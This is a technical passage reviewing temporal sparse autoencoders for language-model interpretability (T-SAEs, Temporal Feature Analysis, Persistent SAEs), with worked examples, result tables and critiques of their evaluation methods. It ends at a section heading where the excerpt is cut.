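The first 20% of the features form the high-level group, or about 3,200 features in a dictionary of 16,000. The reconstruction loss is that of a Matryoshka SAE with two nested sizes, so it adds the error of the high-level features alone to the error of the whole dictionary. Minimising this sum would not by itself keep token-specific features out of the high-level group. In the earlier slot example, the feature for "pink" reduced the error by 2 units. Placed in the high-level group, it would reduce both errors and lower the loss by 4 units, compared with 2 in the low-level group.

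The contrastive term has to outweigh that difference. For a batch of $N$ pairs of neighbouring tokens, let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine similarity between the high-level features of the later token in pair $i$ and those of the earlier token in pair $j$. It is 1 if the same features are active in the same proportions and 0 if the tokens share no active feature. The term is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ji}}}\right],$$

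and the total loss adds $\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}}$ to the reconstruction errors, with $\alpha = 1$ in the experiments. The low-level features have no such constraint and only help to reconstruct what the high-level ones leave over.

The balance between these terms differs between papers. Bhalla and colleagues' formula gives the two reconstruction errors equal weight. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* and Wang and colleagues, who trained their own T-SAEs as baselines, weighted the high-level error by 0.2 and the full error by 0.8. With those weights, moving "pink" to the low-level group increases the reconstruction loss by 0.4 units instead of 2, or by 0.2 in Wang and colleagues' version, which also halves the weighted sum of the errors. The same contrastive term would then sort the features more strongly, so results for one T-SAE may not carry over exactly to another.

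### A batch of two pairs

Suppose a batch contains "inheritance explains" from the snapdragon question and "melted butter" from a cookery lesson. The table gives the contrastive loss for four ways the high-level features could respond.

| High-level features that are active | Similarity within a pair | Similarity across pairs | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same feature on all four tokens | 1 | 1 | 1.39 |
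| A different feature on each token | 0 | 0 | 1.39 |
| One for genetics, one for cookery | 1 | 0 | 0.63 |
| Those two, plus an equally strong one for English prose | 1 | 0.5 | 0.95 |

If the term rewarded only agreement within each pair, a constant feature would score perfectly, as the two topic features do, even though it would be useless for telling texts apart. Comparing each token with the other text removes this easy solution, because a constant feature then scores no better than features that change at every token.

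Pushing the texts apart also penalises some features that capture document-level context. A feature for English prose, for example, makes unrelated English texts look alike and raises the loss from 0.63 to 0.95. Two genetics texts in the same batch would also count as unrelated, so features that distinguish them would lower the loss more than a shared feature for genetics. The contrastive term rewards anything that neighbouring tokens have in common and most other texts lack, which could be a subject, but also an author's habits or a passage typed in capitals.

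The contrastive term is also rather weak. Feature strengths can't be negative, so the similarity can't fall below 0. With 1,000 pairs, each of the two logarithms contributes 6.91 if all the codes are alike and 5.91 if every pair agrees perfectly and shares nothing with the others. Their sum therefore falls by only about 2, from 13.8 to 11.8, and a larger batch would hardly widen that range. Bhalla and colleagues note that contrastive losses were designed for vectors that can point in opposite directions, and they propose a simpler linear version for future work. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which applies the T-SAE loss to video, describes the weight of the contrastive term as a dial, because the contrastive and reconstruction terms compete for the same limited number of active features.

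### Probing individual tokens

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on layer 8 of Pythia-160m and layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using text from the Pile. An average of 20 features were active per token. They compared the T-SAEs with BatchTopK SAEs of the same size and with Matryoshka SAEs that had the same 20/80 split. The Matryoshka SAE is the more informative baseline because it differs from the T-SAE mainly in lacking the contrastive term.

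The main probing test used 20 tokens from each of a number of questions in MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams. The probes predicted each token's exam subject (such as professional medicine), the question it came from, and its part of speech. T-SAEs did clearly better than both baselines on subject and question, with little or no loss on part of speech. The same pattern held in both models and on two other datasets, Wikipedia and the web texts in FineFineWeb.

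These probes classify individual tokens, so they are stricter than the ones Bussmann and colleagues used for the Matryoshka SAE, where a feature could score well while firing on only a few words of a text.

The result for subject is more convincing than the result for question identity. The contrastive loss trains features to be alike within a text and different between texts, which is close to training them to identify the question a token came from. Training includes no signal that two different questions are both about genetics. But if tokens from the same question appeared in both the training and test data of a probe, the subject probe could also succeed partly by recognising the question.

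The two groups of features also specialise, but only partly. The high-level features were better than the low-level ones at subject and question identity, but part of speech was about equally readable from either group. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the part-of-speech result to the Matryoshka setup. This fits the conflict between their assumptions, because a group that has to reconstruct "pink" by itself must also encode that "pink" is an adjective. In the ordinary Matryoshka SAE, the first group held nearly all the useful information for all three tasks.

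### Smoother features or better sorted ones

Adding the contrastive term cost very little on the usual measures. These are the results for Gemma 2 2B:

| SAE | Variance explained | Share of features ever active | Interpretability score | Smoothness, all features | Smoothness, high-level | Smoothness, low-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SAE | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Matryoshka | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
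| BatchTopK | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.13 | – | – |

On Pythia-160m the T-SAE's interpretability score was slightly lower, at 0.81 against 0.83 and 0.85, but the difference is small compared with the standard deviation between features of about 0.16. On the first-letter test, absorption was about the same in the T-SAE (0.24) as in the Matryoshka SAE (0.22). Bhalla and colleagues' figure for split features is higher for the T-SAE (2.19) than for the Matryoshka SAE (1.96), although they describe the T-SAE as having fewer.

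Lower smoothness scores mean smoother features. The T-SAE's high-level features are smoother than the first group of the Matryoshka SAE, but its low-level features are rougher, and its whole dictionary is no smoother than BatchTopK's. The contrastive term therefore seems to have sorted slow and fast features into separate groups more than it made features last longer. This sorting is still useful if the problem is that document-level features are hard to find among thousands of others, because a researcher can now start with the high-level group, which is a fifth of the dictionary.

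The smoothness score itself is a doubtful measure. It takes the largest jump a feature makes between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the activation:

$$\max_t \frac{|z_{t,i} - z_{t-1,i}|}{\lVert x_t - x_{t-1} \rVert_2},$$

and averages this over the features active in a text and then over texts. Take a topic feature that jumps from 0 to 5 at the start of a passage and stays there, and a comma feature that jumps from 0 to 1 forty times. If the activation changes by the same amount each time, the comma feature counts as five times smoother, because its largest jump is smaller.

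Other measures in the appendix avoid this problem by comparing fast and slow variation within the same feature. One, which repeatedly averages neighbouring values, gave 3.85 for the T-SAE's high-level features and 7.94 for the Matryoshka SAE's first group. The low-level features scored 13.96 for the T-SAE and 9.17 for the Matryoshka SAE, and the full dictionaries scored 8.33 and 8.09. So the T-SAE's high-level features do vary more slowly, and the T-SAE still seems to sort slow and fast features into separate groups. A frequency-based measure showed a much smaller difference between the high-level groups, 0.75 against 0.77.

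None of this is strong evidence that the high-level features represent meaning. The loss trains them to change slowly, so we would expect them to do that whatever they represent. The subject probe deserves more weight because it tests something the loss doesn't directly reward.

### Texts joined end to end

To show how the features behave over a longer passage, Bhalla and colleagues joined four texts: a biology question about a herbicide, an 1832 letter from Charles Darwin, the Wikipedia article on *Animal Farm*, and a mathematics question about abelian groups. They plotted the eight most active features of the Gemma T-SAE at every token. The active features changed from one text to the next and had labels such as "Math concepts" and "Historical literature and academic writing". Within the biology question, some of the activity rose and fell with each answer option.

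The baselines' most active features were noisier, or stayed on through all four texts. But choosing the most active features favours dense ones, which fire on a large share of tokens whatever the subject. A Matryoshka SAE could have a good feature for abelian groups that wasn't among its eight most active. The plots are therefore better evidence that topic features are among the most active in T-SAEs than that other SAEs lack them. Some labels are also vague. For example, "Proper nouns and scientific terms" would fit many texts besides a letter by Darwin.

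Several features kept firing after their text had ended and an unrelated one had begun. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the model retains the earlier context and that the T-SAE detects it. This is plausible, because attention can still read the earlier text. The T-SAE's encoder computes each feature from the current activation alone, so something in that activation must be making the feature fire. But the feature could also be too broad, and would fire on the second text anyway. Running the second text by itself would distinguish the two explanations. If the feature stayed at zero, the activations in the original run must have carried information from the earlier text.

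The difference matters to someone monitoring a conversation, because a feature labelled "crime" that still fires ten sentences after the subject has changed reflects what the model has read, not necessarily what the current sentence is about.

### Preference data and steering

Bhalla and colleagues also applied the T-SAE to a dataset from Anthropic in which people chose the less harmful of two chatbot responses. Using the first 1,000 examples, they averaged each feature's activation over each response and compared rejected responses with chosen ones. Features for crime, violence and social etiquette were among those more active in rejected responses, as one would hope. Features for transition words, quotations and formal language were also more active in rejected responses, though they seemed to have little to do with harm.

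Those features led to a simpler difference, which was that rejected responses were longer, averaging 49.2 tokens compared with 37.8 for chosen ones. When one response complied with a harmful request and the other was unhelpful, people preferred the unhelpful one, which was often a single short sentence. A model trained on these choices might learn to be brief or evasive instead of harmless.

The features gave a reason to compare lengths, though counting tokens alone would have revealed the difference. Bhalla and colleagues contrast these features with those from a Matryoshka SAE, such as one for bicycle components. Their own list also contains some noise. The feature with the largest difference was labelled "varied text concepts", and the top 15 included "the word the" and "phone numbers".

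The steering comparison increased one feature at a time in Gemma 2 2B, at strengths from 10 to 15,000. A language model graded each output from 0 to 3 on coherence and on how well it contained the concept in the feature's label. T-SAE features gave a better combination of the two than either the Matryoshka SAE trained for the paper or a public one, and worked over a wider range of strengths. In one example, steering very strongly towards medical case reports with a T-SAE feature still produced a passage about a 42-year-old smoker, while the Matryoshka feature produced a long string of digits.

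Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to the high-level features, which suit steering because steering keeps a feature active throughout a text. Their list of 29 steered concepts complicates that explanation. The high-level group is the first fifth of the dictionary, but 7 of the 29 T-SAE features, including those for vaccines and smells, are numbered outside that range, which puts them in the low-level group. 14 of the matching Matryoshka features are outside the first group. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of the contrastive loss with that of using more general features.

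The matching was also loose. The public SAE's closest match for a "Colorado or colon" feature was a feature for Ohio. Bhalla and colleagues acknowledge that the public SAE's more specific labels may have lowered its success score, since output about a related subject would not count as fully containing the concept.

### Changing the pairs and the groups

The next table shows how results on Pythia-160m changed when Bhalla and colleagues altered the T-SAE. The last three columns show the changes in accuracy for probes with five features on MMLU.

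| Change | High-level smoothness | Subject | Question identity | Part of speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random token up to 24 places earlier | 0.00 | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | 0.00 | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Make a tenth of the features high-level | −0.02 | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| Replace the contrast with a penalty on differences between neighbours | +0.07 | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

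Comparing each token with a random earlier one makes a large difference because adjacent tokens usually share both sentence-level and document-level features. Suppose that one set of features changes every 20 tokens and another every 500. Two adjacent tokens have the same features 95% of the time for the first set and 99.8% for the second. With a random distance of up to 24 tokens, the figures are about 40% and 97.5%, so the loss favours the longer-lasting set much more strongly.

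However, accuracy improved on recognising the question and fell slightly on recognising the subject. This fits the concern that contrasting texts rewards whatever makes a text distinctive. Part of speech also became harder to read, which fits the mechanism in the slot example, where slots used for lasting features are no longer available for token-specific ones. Distant pairs are probably useful for finding features of a particular conversation, but they don't help with finding features for a subject such as genetics.

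Constant features would reduce the penalty on differences between neighbours, $\lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert_2^2$, to zero, but they didn't take over in practice, presumably because the features still had to reconstruct the activations. The share of variance explained rose by 0.01 and the share of features in use by 0.06. However, the high-level features apparently became less smooth, and the probes for subject and question got worse. The comparison between texts therefore seems to matter more for providing information about context than for preventing collapse.

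Bhalla and colleagues tried only two groups. They suggest that more groups could separate features for words, sentences, paragraphs and whole books, but would use more memory. Training already holds two activations in memory for every example instead of one, so batches must be smaller.

### The objection from scattered firing

T-SAEs are trained on the assumption that a feature for a topic should be active on neighbouring tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* observes that conceptual features commonly fire at scattered positions, which is a problem for this assumption. Suppose a genetics feature fires on 40 isolated tokens in a passage of 200. Of the 199 neighbouring pairs, none has the feature active on both tokens and about 80 have it active on one. The contrastive term would never reward the feature for agreement and would often penalise it for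 disagreement, even though its 40 firings identify the topic.

Whether this is a fault in the T-SAE depends on why the firing is scattered. If the topic is present in every activation but fails to get a slot, the contrastive term encourages the T-SAE to give it one, and filling the gaps makes the feature more accurate. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives this explanation some support, having measured signals that lingered after a feature had fired. If the model instead represents the topic only at certain words or at the ends of sentences, a feature that stays on in between describes the text better than it describes the activations. The T-SAE could also move the scattered feature into the low-level group, where a researcher looking for document-level features would miss it.

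Each could be true of some concepts. A subject such as genetics may well persist across tokens, while a refusal, a concession or a change of plan may show up clearly at only a few tokens and still matter for the whole document. Averaging over a passage would pick up both kinds, since an average doesn't depend on which tokens carry the signal.

The contrast between slow and fast features corresponds better to document-level and local information than to semantics and syntax, the terms Bhalla and colleagues mostly use, because a lasting property can be a matter of form as well as meaning.

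### A later use in reinforcement learning

*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) used a T-SAE to study how Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B changes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards the model when its final answer to a problem is correct. The paper classed problems as easy if the base model solved them in all eight attempts, hard if it solved them in none, and medium otherwise. Training on medium problems gave the best results on average.

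The study compared the models using a single T-SAE with 24,576 features, which stayed fixed after its own training. It found 5 features that became more associated with reasoning only when training on easy problems, 4 only on medium ones and 35 only on hard ones. Five of the 35 had readable interpretations, such as logical implication and introducing a hypothesis, and the paper considers the rest most likely to be statistical artifacts. Training on hard problems also suppressed more of the existing reasoning features than training on easier ones did.

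The study chose a T-SAE because reasoning extends over many tokens, but many of the T-SAE's features still followed particular words. One that grew stronger with easy problems fired on "=", and one that grew stronger with hard problems fired mainly on "is". This is partly because the study selected features using Galichin and colleagues' score, which compares a feature's activity on a fixed list of reasoning words with its activity elsewhere and so favours features for cue words.

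A comparison with an ordinary SAE of the same size doesn't have that bias. Each feature had a token on which it activated most strongly, and the 200 most common of these tokens accounted for 68% of the ordinary SAE's features and 66% of the T-SAE's. The T-SAE had fewer features that peaked on digits (3,447 against 4,044) and on punctuation or spaces (1,178 against 1,987), but more that peaked on structural tokens and LaTeX commands. These results don't rule out document-level features, because a feature can peak on one word and remain active on many others. But they suggest that, at least on mathematical text, the contrastive term changed which tokens the features peak on more than how strongly they depend on a few common ones.

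## Separating what context predicts from what each token adds

The T-SAE trains neighbouring tokens to share features, but those features also have to reconstruct what is specific to each token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al.) proposes Temporal Feature Analysis (TFA), which avoids this conflict by splitting each activation into two parts. An attention module builds one part from earlier activations, and a sparse code describes the rest. TFA appears as "Temporal SAE" in the paper's ICLR 2026 version.

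### How the split works

TFA represents an activation as the sum of a predicted part and a new part, which share one dictionary $D$:

$$x_t \approx x_{p,t} + x_{n,t}, \qquad x_{p,t} = D z_{p,t}, \qquad x_{n,t} = D z_{n,t}.$$

To get the predicted part, TFA first converts each activation into a list of feature strengths. An attention step compares the current token's list with the earlier ones and mixes the earlier ones, giving more weight to those that match better. Decoding the mixture gives a direction $c_t$, and TFA projects the current activation onto it:

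$$x_{p,t} = \frac{x_t^\top c_t}{\lVert c_t \rVert_2^2}\; c_t .$$

An ordinary sparse encoder then describes the remainder, where $\sigma$ is TopK or BatchTopK:

$$z_{n,t} = \sigma\big(D^\top (x_t - D z_{p,t})\big).$$

Training adjusts the dictionary and the attention module together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert x_t - D(z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}) \rVert_2^2 + \lambda R(z_{n,t}).$$

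The sparsity penalty $R$, or the limit on active features that replaces it in TopK and BatchTopK, applies only to the new code.

A two-dimensional example shows what the projection does. Let the first coordinate stand for genetics and the second for colour. Two earlier tokens have the activations $(5, 1)$ and $(3, 3)$, and attention weights them equally, so $c_t = (4, 2)$. The current token is "pink", with the activation $(5, 5)$. The projection multiplies $c_t$ by $30/20 = 1.5$:

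$$x_{p,t} = (6, 3), \qquad x_t - x_{p,t} = (-1, 2).$$

The two vectors are at right angles, since $6 \times (-1) + 3 \times 2 = 0$. Their squared lengths are 45 and 5, so the predicted part accounts for 90% of the activation's squared length of 50. One new feature pointing along $(-1, 2)$ would complete the reconstruction.

The new part contains more than colour, though. The predicted part has 6 units of genetics and the activation has only 5, so the new part has −1 unit. The new part can therefore depend on the topic even when it is at right angles to the prediction.

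The term "predicted" is also loose, because TFA uses the current activation both to choose the attention weights and to set the length of the projection. A prediction from the earlier tokens alone would have been $(4, 2)$, with a squared error of 10 instead of 5.

### What TFA assumes

An ordinary SAE treats each token's whole code as independent of the other tokens' codes. TFA assumes independence only for the new code, so the full code, $z_{p,t} + z_{n,t}$, can stay similar for as long as the context does. Lubana and colleagues concede that the new codes may not be independent either. For example, if a genetics exam turned into a recipe, the new codes for the first few words of the recipe would probably all contain information about cooking.

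More practically, the predicted part uses no slots in the sparsity budget, so in the earlier example TFA could save the 100 units from the topic as well as the 400 from the token-specific features.

*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* gives some outside support for using earlier tokens, though it doesn't test TFA's way of doing so. It used earlier features to improve the reconstruction of a later activation. In an example with a gap of one token, the fitted weights were mostly positive, so a feature active on one token tended to contribute to the next activation along the same direction.

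### Reconstruction

Lubana and colleagues trained TFA and three kinds of SAE on a billion activations from Gemma 2 2B. They trained all the SAEs themselves because results with published ones varied greatly by source. The table gives the share of variance explained. "Prediction only" is a separate module trained without a new part, and the last two columns measure the two parts of the full TFA model.

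| Text | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | Prediction only | TFA | TFA's predicted part | TFA's new part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.11 | 0.64 |
| Web text | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.40 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.66 |
| Code | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.14 | 0.65 |

TFA reconstructs activations about as well as the best ordinary SAEs. This suggests that the split doesn't harm reconstruction, but it isn't a gain in efficiency, because TFA also has a predicted code with no limit on the number of active features.

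The predicted part supplies 74% to 81% of the reconstruction's length but explains only 11% to 17% of the variance. Lubana and colleagues attribute this difference to a slow signal that dominates the average size of an activation, while variance reflects changes. But a vector that is the same in every text would also add length without explaining any variance, and it would carry no information about topic. Lubana and colleagues also describe the share of length as in line with the 80% that 500 earlier activations could account for, but that 80% was a share of variance, so the match only weakly supports the split.

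The prediction-only module explained more than twice as much variance as the predicted part of the full model. Much of what context can predict therefore seems to end up in the full model's new part.

The loss rewards only the accuracy of the sum, so the predicted part and the new part compete. Lubana and colleagues found that the new part dominates early in training, and that the predicted part normally takes over after an unstable phase. In some runs the new part suddenly dominated again, which made the predicted part useless. This was rare with Gemma but frequent with Llama until they replaced TopK with BatchTopK. They suggest training the predicted part to reconstruct the activation alone and the new part to reconstruct only the remainder, which would give each a fixed role.

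TFA also needs the earlier activations in order, whereas an ordinary SAE can encode a single activation from anywhere. In a 500-token text, the attention step compares nearly 125,000 pairs of tokens. Lubana and colleagues still ran all their experiments on one H100 graphics processor.

### Stories and event boundaries

Most of the tests of TFA compare the codes of different tokens instead of reading individual features. For short children's stories, Lubana and colleagues used UMAP, a method that maps long vectors into two or three dimensions while trying to keep similar ones close together. They then measured the tortuosity of the path that each text follows from token to token. Lower values mean a straighter path. The ICLR version includes the raw activations and gives these values for one story and one chatbot conversation:

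| Text | Raw activations | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA's new part | TFA's predicted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 76.9 | 108.6 | 86.9 | 1,069 | 98.2 | 2.8 |
| Conversation | 24.8 | 32.2 | 29.1 | 26.5 | 30.0 | 2.0 |

The predicted part follows a far straighter path than anything else. But the raw activations wind almost as much as most of the SAE codes, so the SAEs haven't destroyed a smooth path that was already easy to see. TFA has extracted a smooth path, which mixing many tokens together would tend to produce. A running average over 20 tokens, for example, replaces only one token at each step, so it usually changes slowly whatever the text is about.

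However, mixing earlier tokens doesn't guarantee a smooth path. The prediction-only module also mixes them, and its paths were much more winding than TFA's. Comparing TFA with a plain running average of the activations or of ordinary SAE features would settle how much the learned attention adds.

For a more quantitative test, Lubana and colleagues had GPT-5 write 50 stories in which one event suddenly gives way to another. In one, two girls are looking at the stars when one opens a laptop and types Python code to calculate the average number per night. GPT-5 also labelled the events, and the researchers checked that the boundaries looked sensible. They then subtracted the average code and compared pairs of tokens from the same event with pairs from different events. Predicted codes were much more similar within an event than across events, while the new codes and ordinary SAE codes generally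 had low similarity for both kinds of pair.

Distance could explain some of this result. Two tokens from the same event are usually closer together than two from different events, and any slowly changing code is more similar at nearby tokens. Comparing pairs ten tokens apart, some on the same side of a boundary and some on opposite sides, would control for distance. Events can also differ in vocabulary and formatting as well as content, as when a text switches from prose to Python.

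Lubana and colleagues also added random noise to the activations. The predicted codes then grouped tokens into larger blocks, which the team interprets as evidence of structure at several scales. As the noise increased, the variance explained by TFA fell more slowly than the variance explained by ordinary SAEs, which dropped to about zero at some noise levels. Some robustness is expected because averaging over tokens cancels part of the noise.

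### Garden-path sentences

In a garden-path sentence, the opening words suggest a reading that later words rule out. "The old man the boat" seems to begin with an elderly man, until "the boat" shows that "man" is a verb. When Lubana and colleagues clustered the codes of such sentences, the words were grouped by the misleading reading for ordinary SAEs and by the correct reading for TFA's predicted part.

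They then had GPT-5 write 50 garden-path sentences and 50 unambiguous versions, such as "The sailors man the boat". For each sentence they averaged the codes over the subject, the verb and the object, and measured the cosine similarity between these averages. They reasoned that a code should keep both readings open until the object appears, so the verb should be about as similar to the subject in both kinds of sentence. These are the differences between the two kinds, calculated from the similarities in the ICLR version:

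| Similarity compared | ReLU | TopK | BatchTopK | TFA's new part | TFA's predicted part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb and subject | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.03 |
| Verb and object | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

The predicted part is much steadier for the verb and the subject, but TopK and BatchTopK are at least as steady for the verb and the object.

It isn't clear that a steady code is better here. "Man" is already a verb in "The sailors man" but not in "The old man", so a code that tracked the ambiguity might well differ between them. A code that ignored the ambiguity would also pass this test.

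The clustering result has a related problem. A language model processes text in one direction, so its activation at "man" is identical in "The old man the boat" and "The old man sat down", and no code for that activation can distinguish the two readings. The codes at "the boat" can reflect the correct reading, but the predicted parts at later positions also share more earlier tokens, so they could resemble each other regardless of grammar. A sentence of 20 to 40 tokens also tests much shorter-range context than a document's topic.

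### A map learned within the prompt

Another test uses structure that the language model can't have learned in training. Lubana and colleagues assigned nine random words, such as "apple" and "car", to the points of a three-by-three grid. They generated a random walk of 500 tokens in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid. After enough of this text, Gemma 2 2B starts to predict neighbouring words, and a two-dimensional plot of its activations resembles the grid.

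The predicted part reproduced the grid clearly, while the new part and ordinary SAEs reproduced it only partly. But words that are neighbours on the grid also appear close together in the walk. Even if the nine words had unrelated vectors, averaging those vectors over the last few steps would give neighbouring words similar averages. A method that mixes earlier tokens could therefore produce much of the grid through the mixing alone.

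An intervention gives better evidence. Lubana and colleagues replaced the last token's place on the map with another word's, and checked whether the model then predicted that word's neighbours. Edits to the predicted part worked for 4 of the 9 words, while edits to ordinary SAE codes essentially never worked. The main text says that no other code allowed such edits, but the appendix reports that 2 of the 4 words also responded to edits of the new part. For at least some words, then, the predicted part contains information that the model uses. The test appears in the 2025 version of the paper but not in the ICLR version.

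### Who is speaking

The dialogue test comes closest to document-level context, because a speaker's role lasts for a whole turn. Lubana and colleagues collected activations from the chat version of Gemma 2 2B on the first 350 tokens of 1,000 conversations between users and a chatbot, although they had trained TFA and the SAEs on the base version. In a two-dimensional UMAP plot, only the predicted part cleanly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's. The predicted part also arranged tokens smoothly from early to late.

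Those two patterns may be largely the same one. Most of the conversations had only one exchange within the first 350 tokens, so the user's tokens came before the assistant's. A code that recorded only position would therefore separate the speakers fairly well. Longer conversations, in which the user speaks again after the assistant, would help distinguish speaker from position. A probe could then test whether the predicted part identifies the speaker among tokens at the same position.

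A UMAP plot also can't show that the other codes lack information about the speaker, because it displays the differences that dominate the distances between tokens. An ordinary SAE could have a feature that accurately identifies the assistant's turns but contributes too little to those distances to be visible in the plot. The sparse probes that Bhalla and colleagues used on the T-SAE would find such a feature.

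### Can the predicted part be labelled?

Researchers can label the features in the new part of TFA with the tools they use for ordinary SAEs. For each feature, Lubana and colleagues collected the texts that activated it most strongly and the output words it made more or less likely. They show examples for optimism, manipulation, universities and slang, alongside similar features from Gemma Scope. They inspected these examples by hand and left systematic tests of the features' effects to later work.

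They did not label the predicted part this way. Its code is dense, with many features active at once. About 2,000 dictionary features are used mostly in the predicted code, and the other 8,000 or so mostly in the new one. Yet the predicted code has an effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, of only 20 to 30, compared with about 400 for the new code. Its active features must therefore largely rise and fall together, so a list of the strongest would repeat much of the same information.

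No sparsity penalty encourages a feature in the predicted part to stand for one thing, so although the feature has a direction and one could collect its top examples, there is little reason to expect a clear label. At present, the predicted part can show that two passages are alike, or that a story has moved to a new episode, but not that the subject is genetics. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for named document-level features.

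Lubana and colleagues would see this as only partly a drawback. They argue that a "feature" is often better understood as a curve or surface along which activations move than as a single direction. If they are right, labelling directions one by one would give a misleading picture of context, and the geometry is the right thing to study. They also suggest a version that keeps an ordinary SAE encoder and puts the assumption about time into the sparsity penalty, which might make it possible to interpret the slow part one feature at a time. Training a second sparse dictionary on the predicted part also seems worth trying, since that part has only 20 to 30 directions to describe.

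### Predictable information and high-level information

A text can be predictable in ways that have little to do with meaning, although *Priors in Time* describes the predicted part as abstract and slow-moving. In the snapdragon question, the brackets around (A) and (B) appear before those around (C). The attention step can draw on earlier tokens that resemble the current one, so it could build much of the activation for the third bracket from the first two. The same could happen with a program's indentation, a table's separators, or a word that an author keeps repeating.

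This kind of matching didn't dominate in the short stories, where TFA's predicted part grouped tokens by episode, while ordinary SAEs grouped them by word. But 100-token children's stories contain little repeated formatting. A better test would vary format and subject separately, for example by keeping an exam's layout while changing its questions from genetics to Roman history. If the predicted part barely changed when the subject did, it would mostly reflect the layout.

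High-level information can also be new. When "crosses" first marks a text as genetics, earlier tokens can't predict the subject, so it belongs in the new part. By the time the model reaches "inheritance", much of the same information may have moved to the predicted part. A refusal or a change of plan may last only a sentence and never move there. Lubana and colleagues found features for optimism and manipulation in the new part, which is consistent with this, since the features respond to cue phrases but their labels describe high-level concepts.

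## Features with memory and features spanning several tokens

TFA's predicted part carries context in a dense code that nobody has labelled feature by feature. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, by Haoyan Luo, Mateo Espinosa Zarlenga and Mateja Jamnik, keeps ordinary sparse features and gives each one a memory whose length is learned in training. A temporal crosscoder instead encodes the activations of several tokens together. Unlike the T-SAE, neither method fixes in advance which features are high-level.

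### What earlier features add to a reconstruction

The case for giving features a memory rests partly on the context-correction experiment. Luo and colleagues left a trained SAE unchanged and added to its reconstruction the features that had been active $\tau$ tokens earlier:

$$\hat{x}^{\,\mathrm{ctx}}_t = \hat{x}_t + \sum_i w_{\tau,i}\, z_{t-\tau,i}\, d_i .$$

They fitted the weights $w_{\tau,i}$ on 200 documents. On 100 other documents, they measured how much of the SAE's remaining error this correction removed.

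| Model | SAE | Error removed, one token back | Error removed, further back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | BatchTopK | 0.89% | 0.22% at 32 tokens |
| Pythia-160m | Matryoshka | 0.61% | 0.13% at 32 tokens |
| Gemma 2 2B | both | about 0.40% | about 0.02% at 16 tokens |

These gains are tiny. The BatchTopK SAE on Gemma explains 73% of the variance, so removing 0.4% of the remaining error adds about a tenth of a percentage point. But the correction uses only one weight per feature, the same every time the feature fires, so a better method might get more out of the same context.

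The control also doesn't separate document-level context from local context, because it replaced the earlier features with ones from unrelated text, which changed both the document and the sentence. A gain from one token back could therefore come from two pieces of the same word sharing a feature. A gain from 32 tokens back is better evidence of document-level context, but on Gemma the gain had almost vanished by 16 tokens back.

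The test for signals that linger after a feature fires has a stricter control, because its shuffled texts were stitched together from whole sentences, which preserves local grammar. Over $\tau$ tokens, the signal fell roughly as $\tau^{-0.32}$ in natural documents and as $\tau^{-0.87}$ to $\tau^{-0.92}$ in stitched ones. At those rates, the signal after 512 tokens would be 14% of its one-token value in a natural document and less than 0.5% in a stitched one. The tiny gains from the correction suggest that this lingering signal contributes little to the squared error.

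### A separate rate for each feature

The encoder of a Persistent SAE works like that of a BatchTopK SAE and produces a sparse list of activations $a_t$ from the current token. Each feature then mixes its new activation with its previous state:

$$h_{t,i} = \lambda_i\, h_{t-1,i} + (1-\lambda_i)\, a_{t,i} .$$

The decoder reconstructs $x_t$ from the states $h_t$ instead of from $a_t$. The rate $\lambda_i$ can be between 0 and 0.999, and training adjusts it along with the rest of the SAE. A feature's rate rises if carrying the feature forward helps reconstruct later tokens.

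Suppose each word in "inheritance of pink in crosses" is one token. Suppose also that a fast feature for "pink" has a rate of 0.1, a slow feature for genetics has a rate of 0.9, and each fires with a strength of 10.

| Token | "Pink" activation | "Pink" state | Genetics activation | Genetics state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inheritance | 0 | 0 | 10 | 1.00 |
| of | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| pink | 10 | 9.00 | 0 | 0.81 |
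| in | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.73 |
| crosses | 0 | 0.09 | 10 | 1.66 |

The genetics feature contributes to all five reconstructions even though it fires only twice. Its state is small because the factor $1-\lambda_i$ spreads the strength of each firing over the tokens that follow.

With memory, the topic feature in the slot example could be chosen over token-specific features. The topic has a strength of about 0.7 and could save 0.5 units of error on each of 200 tokens, or 100 units in total. With a rate of 0.9, a topic feature that fired at a strength of 7 on every tenth token would hold its state near 0.7 on average. It would save about 90 of those units and use 20 slots instead of 200. That is 4.5 units per slot, compared with 2 for a token-specific feature.

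However, the encoder sees only the current activation and can't tell whether the state needs renewing, so it would need a trigger that recurs often enough in the text. Luo and colleagues found that slow features fire more often than expected on punctuation and conjunctions, while fast ones favour nouns. Commas would be good triggers because they recur regularly and need few token-specific features. The language model may also gather context at such tokens, which is the explanation Luo and colleagues prefer.

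### How long the features remember

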